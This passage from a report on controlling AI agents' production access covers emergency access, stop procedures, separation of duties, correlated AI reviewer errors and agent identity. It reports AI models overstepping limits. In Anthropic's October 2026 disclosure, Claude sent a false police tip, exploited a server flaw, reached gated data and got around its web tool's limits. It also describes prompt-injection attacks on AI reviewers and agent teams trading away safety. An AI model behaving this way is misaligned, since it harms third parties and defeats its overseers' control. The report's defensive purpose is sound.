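*Controlled BTG* criticizes medical systems for treating emergency access as all or nothing, and proposes writing the override into the ordinary access policy. A company can do the same for an AI agent by specifying which emergency powers the agent has and when it can use them.

#### The agent prepares, and a person opens the access

While the on-call engineer is waking up, the agent can investigate with its read-only access, write out the exact repair and do a dry run. The engineer then reads the proposal and decides whether to grant break-glass access. That access should cover only the commands the engineer has seen and end when those commands finish, so that the agent can't use it for something else.

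This removes much of the delay without letting the agent declare its own emergency. The weak point is that a tired engineer may approve whatever is on the screen, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. Emergency requests should at least be rare enough to stand out. The proposal can also begin with the evidence and the worst likely result and end with the recommended command, so that the engineer has to think about the fault first.

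#### A short list of approved actions

For faults where even a few minutes matter, a team can approve certain actions in advance. Google's AI Operator already handles some minor incidents without waiting for a person. A list for an online shop might look like this:

| Emergency action | Limit | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the previous version of a program | Once per incident | The old version may not work with data that the new one has changed |
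| Switch off a new feature | Only features released that week | Customers may lose work in progress |
| Restart a program | One machine at a time | The restart may erase evidence of the fault |
| Send traffic to another region | Up to 20% of requests | The other region may become overloaded |

None of these is perfectly reversible, so each one needs a limit. The agent should also alert the on-call engineer as soon as it acts, so a person is already responding if the repair fails. If the same alarm returns after the agent's one attempt, the agent has probably misunderstood the fault and should leave the next step to the engineer.

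Deleting backups, turning off logging and granting new permissions don't belong on the list, however urgent the situation seems, because they are hard to undo or make the agent's other actions harder to check. An agent also shouldn't hold the offline lockout keys, because people may need them when an agent, or someone who has taken control of one, has locked everybody else out.

### Stopping an agent

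People also need a way to stop the agent in an emergency. Typing "stop" into the conversation isn't enough, because the agent could misread the instruction or carry on anyway. Ending the agent's program is more reliable, but a cloud service that has already accepted a request to delete a database will usually still delete it. Other copies of the agent may still be running, and the next alarm may start a new one.

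A complete stop therefore has several parts:

1. The safe proxy or gateway refuses every new request from the agent's account, which blocks all the copies that use it.
2. An administrator cancels the agent's credentials, in case it has a route that bypasses the proxy.
3. Somebody ends the running copies and turns off the schedules and alarms that start new ones.
4. An engineer looks for operations that other systems have accepted but not finished, and cancels them where possible.

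A canceled credential may keep working for a while. Some systems check a central list each time they receive a token, so a cancellation takes effect almost immediately. Others accept any token with a valid signature until it expires, without checking whether it has been canceled. If an agent is deleting ten records a second with a token that has an hour left, it could delete another 36,000 after the cancellation. Short-lived tokens limit the damage even if nobody cancels them.

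The administrator also has to know which credentials the agent can use. Canceling the agent's own credentials would not have been enough at PocketOS, where an agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. If an agent uses an engineer's login, canceling that login also locks out the engineer, who may be needed for the repair. Giving the agent a separate account avoids this problem.

Anyone on call should be able to stop an agent without asking permission, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a late one. But stopping halfway through a change to a database's structure could leave it unusable. For long jobs like that, the team needs to decide beforehand whether to finish the current step, undo it or stop immediately. The agent must not be able to restore its own access, and the stop control shouldn't run on the systems that the agent manages. AWS had a similar problem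 during the 2017 S3 outage, when it couldn't update its status page at first because the page's admin console depended on S3.

#### Rehearsing the stop

Barrett and colleagues' advice to test break-glass access regularly also applies to the stop control. A team can start several copies of an agent on a long, harmless job in a test environment, then ask an on-call engineer who didn't build the system to stop them using only the written procedure. The team measures the time from the engineer's decision to the last action any copy completes. It should also try the old credentials from a separate machine, because a dashboard may show an agent as stopped while its token still works.

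The first rehearsal will probably turn up a forgotten schedule or a missing permission. The team can make later ones harder by running them at night, without the usual administrator, or with the company's login system switched off. The team should repeat the exercise whenever the agent gets a new tool or credential, since the old procedure may not cover it.

People also have to be able to manage without the agent afterwards. If it has investigated every alarm for a year, some on-call engineers may never have diagnosed one themselves, and they may hesitate to stop the agent even when they suspect it is causing the damage. A team can prepare them by running some practice outages with the agent switched off from the start.

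## Separation of duties between author and approver

Separation of duties requires a second person to agree to a sensitive operation before it takes effect, whereas break-glass access lets one engineer act alone and have the action reviewed afterwards. Code review and two-person approval are both forms of separation of duties. Both are harder to apply when an agent writes the change, approves it, or does both.

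### Two keys

Saltzer and Schroeder described separation of duties in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they called it separation of privilege and listed it beside least privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because different people can keep the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. Similarly, a colleague who must approve an engineer's command can stop it if the engineer has mistyped it, believed a forged email or decided to steal.

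Companies have long divided a purchase into steps, so that one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorizes the payment. A dishonest buyer can't pay for goods that never came unless the other two help. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked at an accounting firm, argued that business software needs the same division, and that whoever creates or certifies a program for handling transactions shouldn't be able to run it on production data.

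Two accounts are not enough to satisfy the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for whatever a computer system grants permissions to, and call it the unit of accountability. An engineer with two accounts has two principals, and can submit a change from one and approve it from the other. An engineer can also submit a change from an agent's account and approve it from their own.

### What auditors ask for

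Many engineering teams separate duties because an auditor will check. Under control AC-5 of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog that US federal agencies follow, organizations must document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and set permissions that support the split. NIST explains that this reduces "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". For example, the people who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit records, since they could then grant themselves access and erase the evidence.

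Companies that handle payment cards follow a standard called PCI DSS. One of its rules, which WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4* reproduces, separates roles between production and earlier environments "such that only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". A team too small to divide the roles can use extra procedures instead. Requirement 6.2.3.1, which WithPCI also reproduces, applies when staff review code by hand. The reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author", and management must approve the code before release.

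Companies also separate these duties to protect their financial reporting. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. An engineer who could change and deploy the invoicing program alone could send payments to a private account, so auditors look at who can change the programs that handle financial records.

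These rules predate coding agents, and their wording is open to interpretation. AC-5 refers to individuals, while the next control in the catalog, on least privilege, also covers "processes acting on behalf of users". The plainest reading is therefore that "individuals" means people, so two agents working for one engineer don't satisfy AC-5. But NIST's explanation of AC-5 also mentions dividing work among "different individuals or roles", and a company could argue that each of its agents holds a role.

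NIST plans separate guidance for single agents and for groups of agents. By October 2026, it had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but nothing specifically for agents, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* ("super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI). Until NIST releases agent guidance, a company that wants an agent's approval to count toward separation of duties should ask its auditor first.

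### Approving the software as well as the access

Google describes two main ways to affect a production service, which are using administrative access and changing the software the service runs. Two-person approval, which Google calls multi-party authorization, protects administrative access.

By itself, that would leave an obvious gap. An engineer who couldn't get approval to delete some data could write a program that deletes it and have production run the program. Google closes the gap with a control called Binary Authorization for Borg. In outline, it connects three steps:

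1. A colleague reviews the source code before it becomes part of Google's trusted collection.
2. Google builds the runnable program, or binary, from that code in a way that it can verify later.
3. Before the program runs in production, Binary Authorization checks that it came from reviewed code.

The same rule covers the configuration that determines how the program runs. Otherwise an engineer could point an approved program at the wrong database without changing its code.

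This control works for agents without any change. Even if an agent writes a good fix on its own machine, a service that enforces the rule won't run it until the code has been reviewed. The agent also can't get a harmless version approved and then substitute a different one.

The control confirms that a review took place, but not that the reviewer read the code. It also slows early experiments, so Google always runs some programs without it and keeps its most security-critical services on separate machines. Smaller companies can use SLSA, a public specification that includes the main ideas.

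### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two reviewers read the same faulty change. The first misses the fault with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it with probability *pq*, which is 1% when *p* and *q* are each 10%.

Usually the mistakes are related, because a fault that one person finds hard to see is often hard for others too. The correlation *r* measures how closely. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults. To see how it changes the result, let *X* be 1 if the first reviewer misses the fault and 0 otherwise, and define *Y* in the same way for the second. The standard deviation of *X* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and that of *Y* is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). By definition,

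*r* = (P(both miss) − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

and rearranging gives

P(both miss) = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

For two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, the square root is 0.09:

| Correlation | Chance that both miss | Faults that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

If two reviewers each catch 90% of faults, the first will miss 100 out of 1,000. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, the second will catch only 36 of those 100.

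A less accurate reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If the second reviewer misses 30% of faults, but does so independently of the first reviewer, 30 faults in 1,000 get through. That is less than half as many as with the more accurate but strongly correlated reviewer.

### People repeat each other's mistakes

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programmers working separately make independent mistakes. At the time, some safety-critical systems ran separately written programs side by side and compared their answers, which works best if the programs seldom fail on the same input.

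Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

But if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 inputs on which two or more failed, and the actual number was 1,255. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers examined appeared in programs from different universities. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking at the angle between them, but forgot that the points are in line when the angle is 180 degrees as well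 as when it is zero.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Their experiment had no reviewers, but a reviewer who had forgotten the same case as the author would probably have approved the faulty code. People aren't independent checkers either, so a human pair may not reach the ideal of 1% in the table.

### Language models do too

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, for a total of 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these were run on the million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

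Most of the failures came from two conditions that involve fitting three points inside a circle. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Using another company's agent didn't reliably avoid this. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Redundancy still helped a good deal. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. A vote removes a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use several agents, although the result comes from one small, very precisely specified program.

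Approving a program is more like judging one than writing one, so measurements of models as judges are more relevant here. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. On one test set, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

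Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, using the formula

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For these three judges it gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4. Ten weaker open-weight judges had an average correlation of only 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. These figures measure how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how often a majority is right, and the three strong models still made better decisions than the ten weak ones.

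Other studies find that models err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

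The evidence is mixed. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three models on finding errors in chains of reasoning and found little overlap in what they missed. It suggests that combining them could raise detection above 98%. However, one of the three also flagged 29.6% of sound reasoning as faulty, so a team that rejected everything any of the models flagged would reject a lot of good work.

Pairing a strong model with a weak one has the same drawback. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones. Suppose a person settles every disagreement between two judges, so that an error survives only if both are wrong. With the accuracies in the study, the formula gives roughly these results:

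| Pair of judges | Both wrong | Cases a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| A leading model and an open-weight one | 3.6% | 35% |

The second pair lets through a quarter fewer errors but causes more than five times as many disputes.

None of these studies measured AI reviewers on pull requests, so a team shouldn't adopt 0.56 as its own figure. It can roughly estimate its own correlation from past mistakes. Suppose the team gives two reviewers 200 old changes known to be faulty, and each reviewer misses 20. If their misses are independent, about two changes should be missed by both. If 13 are missed by both, the correlation is about 0.6, and the second reviewer is adding much less than the team probably assumed.

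NIST defines independence differently in a control on filtering data between security domains. Two filters are independent if they use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. Two models from different companies might well meet that definition and still miss the same faults. A team may get more independence from a different kind of check, such as a dry run that counts the affected records, because the count doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks.

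### Who is the second person?

GitHub applies this separation to Copilot, its AI coding assistant. An engineer can ask Copilot to write a change and open a pull request. If the repository requires approvals, the engineer's approval "won't count toward the required number", according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, and another reviewer has to approve. An earlier version of GitHub's instructions explicitly applied this rule to the person who had asked Copilot for the pull request.

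When an agent writes code, the engineer who requested it should count as its author and so should not approve it. The engineer chose the goal and described it to the agent, so if they misunderstood how refunds work, they will probably approve code that repeats the misunderstanding. A dishonest engineer could also ask for a hidden way into the payment system, then approve it. The rule does exclude a reviewer who could catch a coding error as well as anyone, since the engineer didn't write the code and may read it with fresh eyes.

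In about 40% of the agents' requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied, only the developer who started the agent examined the code. If those projects had required an approval under this rule, the requests would have had to wait for someone else to approve them.

A rule that stops people from approving changes they requested works only if the system knows who made the request. When a company builds its own agent and gives it an account, the engineer who started the agent may look like an unrelated reviewer, so the company has to add the rule itself. When an alarm starts the agent, nobody has requested the change, so one approval means that only one person has seen it, whereas a change that one engineer requested from Copilot and another approved has involved two. One approval may be enough for a restart script, but for a change to the payment system, a team could ask for two whenever no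 person made the request.

GitHub also separates writing a change from running it. Many repositories have automated jobs, called workflows, that do things like run tests and deploy code, and some workflows can read passwords and other secrets. If an agent edited a workflow, the next run could send those secrets out before anyone reviewed the pull request. So by default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on Copilot's changes until a person has inspected the changes and clicked a button. An administrator can turn this step off.

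### Letting Copilot approve

By default, Copilot reviews a pull request by leaving comments, which GitHub doesn't count as an approval. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot give approvals too. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced the option as a public preview. A company can keep it off everywhere, leave the decision to individual teams, or limit it to certain file paths. If someone adds code after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses, just as a person's would.

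Some changes, such as a spelling correction in a help page, hardly need human review. They can sit for hours before a colleague spends five seconds on them, and they take time from reviewers who already have too many requests. Copilot usually finishes a review in less than 30 seconds, and its reviews aren't affected by fatigue or friendship with the author. If the realistic alternative is a person who approves without reading, Copilot may well catch more problems.

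The arguments against counting Copilot's approval get stronger as the code gets more important. An approver that uses the same model as the author may share its blind spots, and GitHub's announcement mentions no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote itself. If Copilot's approval counts for those too, an engineer could ask Copilot for a change, let Copilot approve it and merge it without a second person seeing it, and the repository would still show the one approval its rules require.

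Two copies of a model also fail Saltzer and Schroeder's test, because a single deception can fool both. An instruction hidden in a file may persuade the first copy to write a harmful change and the second to approve it. With two people, the attacker would at least have to fool each of them.

An engineer can also ask Copilot to review a change again after it refuses. Suppose Copilot wrongly approves a particular harmful change 10% of the time, and each new review is independent. The chance of at least one approval in ten reviews is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A colleague who had turned down the same change nine times would remember and probably alert someone. A team could reduce this risk by sending the change to a human reviewer after Copilot's first refusal.

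Qodo, which sells a competing review tool, points out two more weaknesses in Copilot's review. Copilot skips some kinds of file, including those that list a program's outside packages, so it may not review a change that replaces a safe package with a malicious one. It also takes its review instructions from the version of the code under review, so a pull request can change the instructions Copilot uses to review it.

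File-path limits deal with both of these if administrators set them carefully. They can keep Copilot from approving changes to package lists, workflows and its own instructions. But a path is only a rough guide to risk. For example, a folder of display text may seem safe but include the sentence that tells customers where to send a payment.

Accepting Copilot's review in place of a person's approval looks reasonable for documentation and similar files that can't affect how the system runs, provided a person checks a random sample. For code that handles money, access or customer data, it defeats most of the purpose of separation of duties. A company under PCI DSS would also find it hard to comply with Copilot alone, because the standard calls for review by individuals other than the author and for management approval. Such a company can still use Copilot's review in addition to a person's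 approval.

### When agents divide the work

Separating duties can also lead each person to assume that someone else is looking after safety. Psychologists call this problem diffusion of responsibility, and requiring two keys doesn't solve it.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents behave the same way. In one task, a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. The program was required to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

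No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating just 27 patients and discharging the rest would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two versions of Claude Opus and 5 points or less for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave.

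Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving the agents a group chat and, in other runs, by making each coder wait for a reviewer's approval before finishing. The reviewer could be a dedicated agent, another coder or the project manager. None of these arrangements worked reliably, even when the reviewers were told to test the effect on the whole system.

Two other measures gave uneven results separately but worked best together. In one, the project manager made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety requirements document before dividing the work. With every model, using both measures brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. The combination also did best in the news task, although one model stayed 8 points below a single agent.

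The agents' transcripts help explain why. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or try to fix a harm they had noticed. In the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all five models, but it fell to about 4 after the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. Another Claude model classified these behaviors while knowing how each run had ended, which may have biased its judgments, though it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

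The study used only Claude models and tasks with goals designed to be impossible, so the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary engineering. Still, the reviewers' failure is a warning to companies that plan to have agents approve each other's work. Approving eight parts separately isn't the same as approving the whole, and a coder who expects a review may feel less need to test.

A safety lead doesn't fully satisfy separation of duties, though. The lead in the programming tasks could rewrite any file, so it became an author whenever it fixed something. In other tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. This also worked well with the model they examined most closely. An engineering team could combine the two ideas by having an agent lead test the whole system and fix the problems it finds, then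 having a person who neither requested nor wrote the change approve the result.

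## Identity, records and responsibility

When an engineer approves a change, the system records their name. If the change later deletes customers' orders, colleagues know whom to ask, and the engineer knows they will ask. An agent's account can appear in the same log, but the agent lacks much of what a name there implies about a person.

### What stands behind an engineer's access

Before giving an engineer access to its systems, a company usually checks their identity and references, sometimes checks their criminal record, and has them sign a contract that covers confidential data. Under NIST's control catalog, which contains the separation-of-duties rule AC-5, US federal agencies are expected to screen people before authorizing access, have them sign access agreements, disable their accounts when they leave, and keep a formal process for sanctioning anyone who breaks the rules.

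The engineer then works under a named account, and logs tie that account to each command. An engineer who abuses this access can be fired, struggle to find another job, and end up in court. In May 2023, the US Justice Department announced a six-year prison sentence for a former developer at a technology company. He had used his administrator access to download confidential data, then posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded a ransom of nearly $2 million. He had also cut the retention period of some logs to one day to hide his activity. Investigators traced him partly because a brief internet outage exposed his home network's address.

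Sanctions mainly deter deliberate acts. They couldn't have prevented the mistyped command at AWS in 2017, because nobody chose to make that mistake. They may still make people slower and more careful, as the warning emails to hospital staff suggest.

Like a new employee, an AI agent can have an account and a log, and rehearsals can take the place of vetting. But an agent has no savings, reputation or next job to lose, so withdrawing its permissions limits further damage without punishing anyone.

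### Blameless review

Punishment also harms the company, because an engineer who expects to be fired has a reason to hide what happened. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw, then at Etsy, argued that engineers who make mistakes should be able to explain in detail what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected to happen, without fear of retribution. The company then learns why the action seemed sensible at the time, which it needs to know to stop the next person from doing the same.

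A typical review begins with a timeline that everyone involved helps to write. The group then looks for the conditions that made the mistake easy, such as two servers with similar names, and agrees on repairs, each with an owner and a deadline. GitLab's account of its 2017 deletion follows this pattern.

In a blameless review, the engineer still owes colleagues an honest account and usually helps with the repairs, while managers have to find the time and money for the remaining repairs. Protection from blame covers only honest mistakes, so a developer who shortens log retention to hide a theft can't claim it.

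A company doesn't have to promise an agent protection from blame to get an explanation, but agents' explanations are unreliable, so reviewers have to depend much more on the record of what the agent read and did. The people around the agent still need that protection, because an employee who gave an agent too broad a token has the same reason to keep quiet as one who typed the wrong command.

### Three ways to identify an agent

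Suppose Maria, an engineer at an online shop, asks an agent to delete old test orders. At 2:07 p.m. the agent deletes the live table of customer refunds instead. What an investigator can learn from the database's log depends on how the agent identified itself:

| The agent used | Log entry | What the entry establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's login | maria deleted refunds | The command came from Maria's login | Whether Maria, her agent or a thief ran it |
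| Its own account | cleanup-agent deleted refunds | The command came from the agent's account | Who started the job |
| A delegated token | cleanup-agent, for maria, deleted refunds | The agent was using authority that Maria had passed to it | Whether Maria asked for this deletion |

#### Borrowing a login

In the NIST post *Back to the Future*, two of the agency's identity specialists report that giving agents personal or company credentials has quickly become common. They warn that shared credentials create gaps in accountability.

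The investigator in Maria's case can try to fill the gap with other evidence. Forty commands in three seconds would suggest that a program ran them. Her laptop may also hold the agent's transcript, but the agent was running with her permissions and could probably have edited it.

When an agent uses Maria's login, her manager may blame her for a command she never saw, or she may blame the agent for one she typed herself. Security specialists use the term non-repudiation when records are strong enough that a person can't credibly deny an action later. Sharing the login removes that protection from the records of everything Maria does, including work that involves no agent.

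#### A separate account

When the cleanup agent has its own account, its actions are no longer logged under Maria's name. But if 20 engineers can start the agent, the log entry doesn't show which of them did.

It can also hide a misuse of the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates. A malicious insider without administrator rights asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because it has permission and the system doesn't check whether the insider does. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

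A job number can fill much of the gap if the database records it and a separate system records who opened the job. When an alarm starts a job, no user has made a request, so a separate account may be the most accurate choice. The job record can then name the alarm and the engineer who looks after the agent.

#### A delegated token

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting software act with limited permissions. An extension published in 2020, called token exchange, can put both names into one token:

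1. Maria logs in and starts the job, and the agent's program receives proof of her identity.
2. The program sends that proof, together with the agent's own credential, to the company's authorization server, which issues tokens.
3. The server checks that this agent may act for Maria. If so, it issues a new token with Maria as the subject and the agent as the actor.
4. The agent presents the token to the database, which checks it and logs both names.

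If the cleanup agent passes part of the job to another agent, the next token can list the whole chain. The extension also allows impersonation, in which the token names only Maria, so a company can adopt the standard and still get the same log entry that a borrowed login would produce.

The authorization server can use the two identities to narrow the agent's permissions as well. Let *U* be the set of actions Maria may take, *A* the set the agent may take, and *T* the set the task needs. The server can issue a token that permits only

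*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

which means the actions that appear in all three sets. The insider's request to delete the firewall logs would fail, because the insider has no right to delete them. If *T* covers only the table of test orders, the agent can't delete the refunds at all. The standard doesn't require this rule, so the company has to write it into the server's policy.

Even with a delegated token, the log entry would be the same whether Maria typed the wrong table name, the agent misread a correct request, or a customer planted an instruction in the comment field of an order. To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs Maria's exact request, the text the agent read, every command with its result, and the versions of the model and its instructions.

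One harmless replay of the job is weak evidence that the agent wasn't at fault, because identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes. The directorate also recommends running agents without write access to logs, so that they can't do to them what the developer did to his employer's.

If Maria clicked "allow" on the deletion, the log records her click but not whether she understood the command. According to NIST, users who habitually approve without thinking undermine the accountability that approval was supposed to provide. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and in a real company's log each of those approvals would have looked like informed consent.

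Tokens can also be stolen. Most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key and makes the holder prove that it has the key. A token like the one that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file would then have been useless unless someone had stored the key with it.

### Standards and official guidance

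Much of the official work on agent access dates from 2026 and is voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January. The framework recommends that organizations assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too much after it has performed well for a while.

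*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released in February for a project on agents' identities. It consists mostly of questions, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, how to keep tamper-proof records of its actions and intent, and how to tie those actions back to a person's authorization.

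The paper proposes building on existing standards. Besides OAuth, it lists SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities they can prove cryptographically, and SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts. At first, the project would cover only agents inside organizations, where an employer can see both the agent and the systems it uses.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still soliciting comments. The center has published a summary of the responses and now takes feedback continuously, but it has not yet published the draft project description. A company that wants delegated tokens today has to build them from general standards, without finished NIST guidance for agents.

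The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published more concrete advice in May. They recommend that:

- each agent have its own cryptographic identity, and not share keys with other agents;
- the organization keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that aren't on it;
- no agent be able to change its own permissions;
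- written policies say who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

The register should help with the forgotten copies and schedules that make an agent hard to stop. The guidance also suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person only when the stakes are high. This recommendation looks weaker, because agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so three approvals may be little more reliable than one.

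The same agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many of the companies that let agents repair production have already gone beyond that. The guidance doesn't bind them, but a customer who lost data could cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, used a form on a website for the Philadelphia police to send a false tip indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

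Anthropic told the police about this on October 7, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. Both organizations had a record of the tip throughout that time.

The case is one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. The report sorts them into four groups, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. An engineer who did some of these things at work would risk dismissal and possibly prosecution.

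Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behavior as much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed over the summer. According to Fortune, its report classifies most of the behavior as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. The company also said it was changing its training.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), says the access will stay off until the company is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. It adds that a review that began in July uncovered the cases.

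#### Records nobody had read

The break-ins from the summer had also gone unnoticed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had broken into knew about the first three until the last week of July, and Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had just disclosed a break-in of its own. One of the three went undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

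Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access, but the search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, which had been on record since January.

People alone can't read everything. When Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. At one minute each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read just those. Anthropic had Claude read them, which was probably the only practical choice, though a model may overlook behavior that it would engage in itself.

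Without the records, Anthropic couldn't have found the January break-in or warned the company affected. But reading a log after seven months is too late to stop an agent or repair the damage while it is small. A policy that requires companies to keep logs is incomplete unless it also specifies who reads them and how soon.

Sorting actions by whether they leave the organization is one way to make the reading manageable. Suppose a company's agents take 5,000 actions a day, and 20 of those send something to an outsider, such as a form, a payment or an email. A person who spends three minutes on each can check those 20 in an hour, or approve them beforehand. Software can scan the other 4,980, and a person can read a random sample of them. If the Philadelphia tip had been on a list of outgoing actions, somebody might have caught it the same day.

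The website's owners had no good way to do this checking for Anthropic, because they received an ordinary form with nothing to tie it to a particular model or test. NIST acknowledges that organizations may struggle to distinguish outside agents from people, and its planned project leaves such agents for later. In practice, only Anthropic could connect the tip to Claude, so the police depended on the company to look and then tell them. Other companies' agents may appear to make fewer mistakes only because nobody has searched for those mistakes, and heavy criticism of Anthropic, which did search, could discourage other companies from searching.

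### Who answers for the harm

A court can't usefully fine an AI agent, which owns nothing and isn't a legal person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that judges often consult, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, as an employee or estate agent can be.

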